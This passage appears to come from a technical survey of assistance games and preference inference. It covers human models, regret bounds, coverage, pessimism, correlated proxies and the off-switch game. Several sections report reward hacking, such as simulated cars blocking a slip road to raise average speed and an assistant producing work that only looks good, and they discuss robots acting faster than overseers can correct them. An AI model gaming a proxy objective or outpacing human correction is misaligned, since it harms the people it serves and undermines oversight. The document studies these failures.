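Milli and Dragan describe a person who shows a robot how to get somewhere. The robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. One route crosses the grass, and an equally good one follows the pavement. A literal person only wants to get there. If the grass is fine to walk on, she takes either route with equal probability, and otherwise she takes the pavement. A pedagogic person wants the robot to learn, so she always takes the grass if it is fine to walk on.

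A literal robot assumes that the person is not trying to teach it, while a pedagogic robot assumes that she is. Both conclude that the grass is fine to walk on if she walks on it, but they disagree if she takes the pavement. Starting from even odds, the literal robot then lowers the probability that the grass is fine to 1/3, while the pedagogic robot lowers it to 0 because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were fine. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) recommended pedagogic robots because people learn from each other faster when teachers choose informative actions and learners expect them to.

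Suppose the robot then has an errand of its own. Crossing the grass gains 10 if the grass is fine and loses 10 if it isn't, and the pavement gains nothing. The robot can also ask first, at a cost of 2. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot asks, since this is worth 10/3 − 2 ≈ 1.3 on average. The pedagogic robot thinks it already knows the answer and takes the pavement. The average gains are:

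| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 5 | 4 |
| Literal person | 2.5 | 3.5 |

### Which wrong assumption costs less?

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order in every game with a shared payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff of a person H and a robot R, with the subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

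The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The person's teaching doesn't have to be optimal, as long as it doesn't make things worse.

So mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. But which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. In the example, the pedagogic robot gains 1 if the person is teaching and loses 1 if she isn't, so it is the better choice if more than half of people teach. The break-even point will be different in other games.

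### A test with sixty people

To see how real people compare, Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 participants from an earlier experiment. The participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and then cross a different grid, and they earned the learner's points as well. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles. The robots had to guess the reward function from the route.

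The pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. But when people were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one. The theorem predicts the opposite, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did do better when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

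Thirty per cent of the teachers fitted the literal model better than the pedagogic one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent. People evidently differed from the pedagogic model in other ways too, and those differences reduced the literal robot's accuracy less.

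Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about what the teachers wanted did not improve. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. A model's score for predicting what someone does, given what she wants, equals its score for inferring what she wants from what she does plus its score for predicting what people do in general, apart from a constant that depends on the prior. A model can therefore raise its total by gaining more on the second score than it loses on the first.

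The proof that better prediction can mean worse inference relies on a special case. Nine observations come from people with one of two preferences. A model that matches the observed frequencies exactly gives all nine true preferences a joint probability of 0.125, while a less accurate model gives them 0.148. But the prior gives the two preferences equal probability, although two thirds of the observations come from people with the second one, and the less accurate model's error happens to offset this mismatch. With the right prior, the exact model would also reach 0.148.

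*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the opposite result from a study in which people worked with the robot directly. People who picked ingredients for a recipe succeeded more often with a robot that expected teaching than with one that didn't, and most preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, which is what the robot that expected teaching assumes people do. Perhaps people teach as the model predicts when the informative action is obvious, as with ingredients, and improvise when it isn't, as on the grid.

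### Teaching with a single move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe games in which one informative action is enough. In their block-building example, two blocks remain, and the person places hers first. The first possible shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores -1. As described earlier, a literal robot that initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.3 will complete the second whatever the person does.

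A pedagogic robot can avoid this because someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting on top. If she always does so, a block at the side can only mean the first shape. She starts on top because a literal robot is almost undecided after a block at the side and could easily put the last block in the wrong place, but is sure of the second shape after a block on top. The pedagogic robot takes this reasoning into account when it interprets her move.

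Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this one round of reasoning is enough for an optimal pair of policies if two conditions hold. Each goal must have best signals that no other goal shares, and giving those signals must not reduce the reward. The pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Many games fail the first condition. For example, a person with only two possible moves cannot give each of three goals its own signal.

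The proof also assumes perfectly rational players. If the robot assumes β = 2 for the person, and she assumes β = 1 for the literal robot she has in mind, placing a block at the side raises the probability of the first shape from 0.3 to 0.66, which is enough for the robot to build it. But if the prior is 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.18, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

Now suppose the person isn't teaching at all, and starts with either block when she wants the second shape. With perfectly rational players and the prior of 0.3, the average scores are:

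| What she wants | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0 | 2 |
| Second shape | 2 | 1 |

The literal robot is slightly better on average (1.4 against 1.3), as Milli and Dragan's ranking requires. But it fails everyone who wants the first shape, while the pedagogic robot fails half of those who want the second. Someone the pedagogic robot fails can learn to start on top, whereas nothing she does will get the first shape out of the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a similar point in reply to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a robot that treats actions as signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong. This argument is good when people have time to learn the signals, but weaker for a first encounter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have not tested the method with people.

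### People who are still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what she likes, and who can only teach the robot what she already knows. In each round she asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one she gets, and she sees how good it was. The robot sees her requests but never how good the option was. Unlike a passive observer, the robot affects what she learns, because it chooses which options she tries.

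A simple robot gives a person whatever she has asked for most often. It makes only a limited number of mistakes if she already knows the best option and asks for it most often, but it may never stop making them if she is still learning. Suppose she has one bad meal at the better of two restaurants and asks for the other from then on. The robot settles on the other one too, and she never finds out that the meal was bad luck. To prevent this, the robot can make her keep trying every option, but less and less often. Her average regret then shrinks to zero, as long as she asks most often for the option with the best results so far.

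A person who chooses badly on her own can be the easiest to help. Someone who follows the crude rule of repeating a choice after a success and switching after a failure keeps returning to bad options forever, but her requests reveal every reward to the robot. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, such a person had a regret of only 3.5 with a robot that understood her rule, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without a robot.

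That requires the robot to know her rule. The study trained a robot for each of six rules and then tried it on simulated people who followed each of the others:

- *Greedy*: choose the option with the best results so far, apart from occasional random choices.
- *Win-stay*: repeat after a success and switch after a failure.
- *Thompson*: choose each option as often as it seems likely to be the best.
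- *Credible limit*: favour options that could still turn out to be very good, with some randomness.
- *Gittins*: follow a near-optimal plan for balancing exploration against immediate reward.
- *Expert*: know the best option from the start and choose it, apart from occasional random choices.

The table shows how much reward the robot added over 50 rounds compared with no robot, so a negative number is harm.

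| Her actual rule | Robot assumes greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Credible limit | Gittins | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
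| Expert | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

A wrong assumption about the person did harm in 16 of 30 cases. The most harmful mistake was treating a greedy learner as an expert. The safest choice was to assume the person was a greedy learner, which helped everyone except the Gittins learner. She chose so well on her own that even a robot with the right model made her slightly worse off.

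All the people in the study were simulated, so nobody knows which row real people belong in. Researchers use the credible-limit rule as a model of human choices, and in that row even the expert assumption helps. The simulated people also followed the same rule whatever the robot did. A real person who notices that a robot keeps overruling her might start asking for things differently.

### Telling the person what to do

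Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need no model of how people behave, because their theorem tells the person how to behave. In each of T rounds the person learns her current preference θₜ and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Assistance regret compares their total with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ r(actual play; θₜ)

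The maximum is over all pairs (π_H, π_A), where π_H maps the person's preferences to her actions and π_A maps her actions to the assistant's responses. The earlier guarantee is for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

An example shows why α isn't 1. A person has three buttons, and the assistant has to decide what each one does. Each possible response satisfies some of her wishes, and the best plan picks the three that together satisfy the most. This is a classic hard problem, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best result unless P = NP. This result implies the same limit for assistance games, under the slightly stronger assumption that RP and NP differ.

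In the solution, the person's algorithm calculates what a central planner would have both players do, and she carries out her half. This plan rarely changes, so the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of her actions and updates it with the reward that follows. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus the regret from relearning after each change of plan, which gives the T to the power 3/4 bound mentioned earlier. If the two agree on a code beforehand, she can announce each new plan through her actions, and the exponent drops to 1/2, which is the best possible.

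These rates are slow. If the person and the assistant each have ten actions, and the constants and logarithms in the bounds are set to 1, the first algorithm needs about a trillion rounds before the average shortfall per round is below 0.1. The version with a code needs about four million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so the actual number of rounds needed could be much lower.

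Two strong assumptions replace the human model. The person has to run a prescribed algorithm far too complicated to carry out in her head. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, which the assistants in the earlier sections never do. If the reward is in practice a rating, the assistant may again learn to produce work that only looks good.

If the person ignores the instructions, the theorem no longer applies to the pair. The assistant still learns nearly the best fixed response to each of her actions, given how she uses them, but that response may often be wrong. If she has three equally common wishes and always presses the same button, even the best response is right only a third of the time.

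The guarantee also fails if her preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose she has three possible wishes and two buttons, and the assistant has to name her wish. A fixed code that ignores her rarest wish would, in hindsight, have been right at least two thirds of the time. But after seeing a given button, the assistant can name only one wish with probability above one half, so with two buttons there is always a wish that the players get right at most half the time. An opponent who knows how they choose can pick such a wish every round, so they fall short of the fixed code by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round, however many rounds they play. With k buttons and more than k wishes, the average shortfall can be at least (k − 1)/(2k + 2).

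Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state this limit for α = 1. With four buttons and five wishes, their argument also rules out the 63 per cent guarantee, because 63 per cent of 4/5 is just above one half. A person whose tastes change through habit or boredom isn't trying to defeat her assistant, so she may well do better than this, but no theorem here guarantees it.

People find milder instructions easier to follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's choices closer to the model that a learning algorithm assumes, without changing what they want. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a map. One model assumes that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more reward. Another assumes that they prefer the clip in which it makes better decisions, even if the reward comes after the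 clip ends.

Showing people the relevant totals brought them close to either model, but this requires already knowing the reward function. Training them to follow a model also worked well. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings. On a new task, the training had no effect for one of the models, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the procedure was too tiring. So people can learn to fit an assistant's model, but what they learn may not carry over to the next task.

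### An assistant that real people tried

Laidlaw and colleagues kept the human model fixed while training their assistant, then tested it with people who were free to adapt. The assistant helps build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard learning method failed, probably because most of the assistant's early guesses about the plan were wrong and reduced the reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

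The human model combined imitation of recorded players with planning. This simulated player needed 245 actions to build 90 per cent of a house alone, but with the assistant it needed 179 and built slightly more. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant on each of the eight human models described earlier and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained on reward-maximising players, including the one that approximates Boltzmann rationality, did worst.

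In the main study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four ways, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove other misplaced blocks itself.

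This is the best evidence in this section that an assistant can help people who depart from its model. The model came from recordings of only five players, so at least 11 of the 16 participants were new to it. Those recordings included sessions with a human helper, which may have mattered, because models trained only on people building alone were slightly worse at predicting what people did with help. But the averages don't show whether the assistant slowed anyone down. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since a person could undo a wrong block by breaking it, and the assistant could learn from the correction.

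## Does a small error in estimated preferences mean little harm?

A small error in estimated preferences reliably means little harm only if the error is small in every situation the assistant might bring about. If the error is small only on average over the data, the person can lose a great deal, because an assistant that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick options it overrates.

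### When the estimate is close everywhere

Suppose the inferred reward never differs from the true one by more than ε. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ, so the two reward functions can disagree about a policy's expected return by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best one by the assistant's estimate. As with the bound for belief errors, the assistant can overrate π̂ and underrate π* by at most this limit each, so the regret is at most twice the limit. Writing J for the true expected return, we get

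J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the regret is at most 2 per cent of the highest possible return. Skalse and Abate derive regret bounds in the same two steps.

The bound can't be improved. If one option is worth 0.51 per step and another 0.49, an assistant that values both at 0.50 may choose the worse one every time, which loses 0.02 per step and 2 in total. The bound also holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, because the derivation doesn't depend on where actions lead.

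### When the estimate is close only on average

An assistant that learns from data usually knows at best that its error is small on average over situations like those in the data. To turn this into a bound on regret, we need to know how much more often a policy meets a situation than the data do. Let d(s, a) be the share of the data in which someone takes action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of a policy's discounted time that it spends doing the same. Theorists call μ the policy's occupancy measure. If the ratio μ/d is never above C, for any policy and any situation, then no policy's average error is more than C times the average error over the data, and

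J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2Cε/(1 − γ)

The coverage factor C is 1 if every policy does just what the data contain, and a large C means poor coverage.

Suppose an assistant orders meals for someone with a peanut allergy, and has learned her preferences from 10,000 meals. About half were good meals worth 10 to her, and all but one of the rest were dull meals worth 0. The assistant values all of these correctly. The remaining meal contained peanuts and was worth −50, but the assistant values it at +50, perhaps because she finished it before the reaction started. The average error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, the same as before. But the assistant now orders peanuts every time, and she loses 60 per meal compared with a good one. Here C is 10,000, so the bound allows a loss of up to 200 per meal.

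Testing the assistant on more data of the same kind would probably not reveal the mistake, since a fresh sample of 1,000 meals would have a 90% chance of containing no peanuts. The harm also depends on the direction of the error. If the assistant had valued the peanut meal at −150, the average error would be the same, but she would lose nothing.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that such errors are possible in quite general settings. In its main model, the states of the world form a continuum and values vary continuously from 0 to 1. For any limit above zero on the share of states the estimate may get wrong, some estimate within that limit leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst state. The proof constructs such an estimate by adding a thin spike to the true values at the worst state, much like the spike in the lamp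 example.

Cross and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an estimate, and that the estimate they construct isn't very natural. The peanut meal example is more natural, because an assistant has the least evidence to correct a mistake in rare situations.

### Avoiding what the data do not cover

An assistant can protect the person through pessimism, which means distrusting its estimates where it has little data. It subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated value, with larger penalties for policies that the data cover badly, and then picks the policy with the highest result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this helps because the guarantee then depends only on how far the assistant underrates the best policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

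*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a version of this for single decisions. If e limits the estimation error and C* is the coverage factor of the best policy alone, a pessimistic learner's regret is at most

2e√(C* − 1)

For the meals, C is one divided by a meal's share of the data, and the penalty is e√(C − 1). The root-mean-square error is 1, because one error of 100 contributes 100²/10,000. With e = 1, the assistant calculates:

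| Meal | Estimated value | Penalty | Pessimistic value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Dull | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Peanut | 50 | 100 | −50 | −50 |

It orders good meals, and the theorem limits the regret to 2 per meal.

This works only if the assistant knows roughly how wrong it is. With e = 0.3, the peanut meal scores 20 and a good meal 9.7, so the assistant orders peanuts again. To avoid this, it has to assume an e of at least about 0.4. *Pointwise or Pairwise* lists the need to know e and the coverage of every policy among the difficulties of using pessimism in practice. A wrong human model makes this worse, because the usual way to set e allows only for sampling error and not for the error that remains however much data the assistant has.

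Pessimism also can't make up for missing data about the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the data never include something the best policy does, no algorithm can be guaranteed to outperform the policy that produced the data. Even if they do include it, the number of samples needed grows with C*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that coverage usually limits such a learner more than the complexity of its model does. A model with only five features still needs a very large dataset if C* is 10,000.

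For preferences between whole courses of events, coverage can be measured at each step or over the whole course, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the data include the best action half the time. No single step then has a coverage factor above 2, but only one course of events in 1,024 gets every step right. The guarantee in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) depends on the smaller, per-step factor. But it assumes that people compare courses of events by the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover someone whose choices depart from that model.

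Pessimism isn't always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a learner that uses its estimates directly, in a form of RLHF that penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. This penalty already provides some of the protection that pessimism would.

The assistant can also collect new data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that if the first batch of comparisons is well designed and later batches come partly from the learner's latest policy, coverage stays near its best in every later round. In the meal example, new data about the assistant's own choices would soon correct the mistake. But if the assistant can get those data only by serving the meal, she has to have another allergic reaction first, so asking her to compare two menus would be much safer.

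### Using inferred preferences somewhere new

Hong and colleagues don't bound regret because the assistant may use the inferred rewards in a new environment, which is the main reason to infer rewards instead of copying behaviour. In a new environment, we can't know which situations the assistant's policy will bring about, so we have no coverage factor. They add that they measure error as a distance between parameters, and that a small change in a parameter might change some rewards a lot.

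We can still get a weak bound without knowing the environment if we also assume that changing the parameters by a distance x never changes any reward by more than x. The bound for estimates that are close everywhere then applies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. For an estimation error of 0.2, which Hong and colleagues' theorem allowed in an earlier example, this bound limits regret to 2 × 0.2/0.01 = 40 out of a possible 100. Few people would want an assistant with such a weak guarantee.

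Another approach is to measure the distance between reward functions in a way that tracks regret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC. It first adjusts each reward by averages over states and actions, which cancels any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over some chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that

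regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · distance/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K is another coverage factor: at no time may the best policy for either reward function make a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the chosen distribution.

The result applies to unseen environments as long as K stays finite. With 10 states and 4 actions, a uniform distribution ensures that K is at most 400. But if K = 400, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the distance must be below about 0.000003 for the bound to fall to 2. A uniform distribution also includes transitions that never occurred in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that inferred rewards are inaccurate on those transitions, so EPIC may compare the two functions where one of them is unreliable.

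The STARC distance, which Skalse and Abate used to show the damage from a wrong discount factor, comes from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*. It ignores potential shaping, the overall scale of the rewards, and differences in how a reward is spread over an action's possible results when the average is the same. Suppose the inferred rewards rate policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

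J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · distance

where J_max and J_min are the true returns of the best and worst policies, and U is a constant. A similar result holds in the other direction: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same quantities. So a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

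However, STARC depends on the discount factor and on where actions lead in one particular environment. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could have the second property in every environment, because every policy has zero regret in an environment where actions make no difference, however wrong the inferred rewards are. Skalse and colleagues' theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

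The two bounds also measure loss against different things. EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, so a loss of 1 looks small when rewards are around 100. STARC's bound compares it with the difference in value between the best and worst policies. If that difference is only 1, a loss of 1 is the most the person could lose.

Skalse and colleagues compared these distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, STARC ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order. But it estimated the distance between two equivalent reward functions as 0.90, when the true distance was 0. Its estimate for exactly opposite reward functions was 1.71. Estimates this inaccurate can help someone choose between reward functions, but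 they can't be used to bound regret. Calculating either distance from the true rewards also requires knowing those rewards, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

### When the estimate leaves something out

An estimate can also be wrong because it omits something the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, and the person is better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

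Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the four quantities start at 1, 3, 7 and 6.4, for a utility of 17.4, and cannot fall below 0. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility first rises to about 19.7. In the end, revenue and engagement are both 7.1, diversity and well-being are 0, and utility is 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

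Here the floor at 0 limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. This typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. If the requirement is met and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever route the robot takes.

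Both conditions matter. If utility is the sum of two attributes, and the resource limit also applies to their sum, the robot can trade one for the other forever without making the person worse off. If nothing that matters can fall very far, the loss is limited, as in the example. The theorem is most worrying for things people take for granted until they are nearly gone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its present level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. This is hard because the robot has to protect things that nobody told it about. The second is for the person to update the objective regularly, so that it always includes the attributes she would currently gain most from. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared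 with how often she intervenes. A wasteful robot could destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before she reacts. If the robot might do this, the best she can do is switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both remedies leads to the best feasible state.

An assistant whose objective includes every attribute can still cause a loss if the weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant that trades off meals served, m, against customer satisfaction, s. Suppose m² + s² cannot exceed 100, and the owner values 2s + m. The best choice is worth 22.4 to her. An assistant with the weights reversed maximises 2m + s, and its choice is worth 17.9 to her, a loss of 20 per cent. As its weights shift further towards meals, its choice approaches serving as many meals as possible and ignoring satisfaction, which is worth 10. It can't do worse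 than that, because it values both attributes and so never gives up some of one without gaining some of the other. Cross and colleagues prove that, whenever every attribute is included, the worst result is the worst state in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another.

### Staying close to a policy that works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, bound the loss relative to a base policy, such as the way people already do the task. They call an estimated reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations that the base policy brings about. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. For a policy that never does anything the base policy never does, they prove that

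true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in units of its reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is large when the policy often does what the base policy rarely does.

In the meal example, suppose the base policy is the habits that produced the 10,000 meals. The estimated and true values then have a high correlation, 0.98. But a policy of always ordering peanuts has a χ² of 9,999, compared with 1 for always ordering good meals.

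Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition. They ask which of all the reward functions with correlation r would be worst for a given policy, and this leads to a tighter bound. The gains per meal over the base policy are:

| Policy | Gain by the estimate | True gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | True gain guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | Actual gain |
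|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good meals | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Always peanuts | 45.0 | −55.6 | −55.0 | −55.0 |

An assistant that maximises either guarantee orders good meals. But nobody observes the true rewards, so somebody has to guess r. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a learned reward will have a high r if it predicts the true reward well on fresh data from the base policy. A wrong human model can prevent this. For example, an assistant that mistakes a habit of booking whatever comes first for a preference could infer rewards that correlate negatively with the true ones, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

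Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulations with flawed objectives. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed blocked a motorway slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. The researchers compared a χ² penalty on the occupancy measure with the usual RLHF penalty, which depends only on action probabilities. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

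| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Usual penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the result was worse than the base policy every time. The glucose simulation shows why comparing actions is not enough. A policy that saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so the improvement comes only from using χ².

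These results are probably too favourable, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody could choose it that way in practice, and they chose r by worst-case reward instead. Their method had better worst cases than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with broadly similar true rewards. However, some of the trained policies did things that the reference policy never did, which in theory makes the worst case unbounded. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case figures and reported separately how often they occurred.

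### Regret and harm come apart

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound concerns harm relative to the base policy, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure harm relative to the initial state of the world. The choice of baseline can change whether an assistant counts as harmful. Suppose a patient's quality of life is 10 now and would fall to 6 without treatment. Her current doctor would keep it at 9, and the assistant keeps it at 8. The assistant harms her by 2 compared with the start and by 1 compared with the doctor, but it doesn't harm her compared with no treatment.

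STARC's regret bound can also limit harm, since it applies to any pair of policies. If the assistant rates its own policy at least as highly as the baseline policy, the bound limits how much worse its policy can really be. This helps only if somebody can carry out the baseline policy in the same environment. An assistant that replaces a doctor whose skills it lacks can have no regret and still leave the patient worse off than before.

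We also have to decide whether to compare averages or individual cases. A counterfactual account of harm compares what happened to each person with what would have happened to them otherwise, and one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss. Suppose a drug is worth 1 to 999 people in every 1,000 and −900 to the other one, nobody can tell beforehand who that will be, and going without the drug is worth 0. Patients are better off with the drug on average, since it is worth (999 − 900)/1,000 = 0.099. If it is the best treatment available, an assistant that prescribes it has zero regret. But by the counterfactual account, prescribing it does 900 of harm to one person in 1,000, an average of 0.9 per patient.

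A milder drug worth 0.09 to everyone would have a regret of 0.009 and harm nobody. If the figures are right and everyone starts out with the same risk, each patient would do slightly better on average with the stronger drug, so it isn't obvious that the assistant should choose the milder one. But the case for the stronger drug depends on a rare outcome, and estimates tend to be worst for rare outcomes. If the rare reaction is really worth −1,100, patients who take the stronger drug are worse off on average than with no drug.

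The reverse case is more ordinary. An assistant could save someone ten hours a week but saves her only one, because it has misunderstood which chores she dislikes. Its regret is nine hours a week, but its harm is zero compared with having no assistant.

A small average regret can also include a rare disaster. An average of 0.01 per decision may mean a loss of 0.01 every time, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100. In the second case, someone who makes 10,000 decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such loss. The average is a fair summary of what happened to her if she can recover, but later good decisions don't make up for the loss of her life or her home. The guarantees for repeated play also assume that there will be a next round.

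Discounting can also hide irreversible losses. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assistant causes the person to lose everything permanently at step 500. The total discounted value of all later rewards is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 0.66, so a guarantee that regret will not exceed 2 allows this. The same guarantee allows a total and permanent loss at any time after about step 390. If she cares that little about the distant future, the guarantee reflects her preferences. But designers often choose a discount factor because it makes the calculation easier, and then the bound may do little to limit later harm to her.

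## Does uncertainty about preferences keep a mistaken assistant safe?

Uncertainty about preferences keeps a mistaken assistant safe only if the assistant is uncertain about the thing it has wrong, because that doubt gives it a reason to ask before it does something irreversible. If it never doubted what it has wrong, more data can make it even more confident.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give a robot three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

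Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U. A rational person approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, deferring is at least as good as either alternative. Its advantage over the better of the two is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. The robot therefore gains from deferring whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

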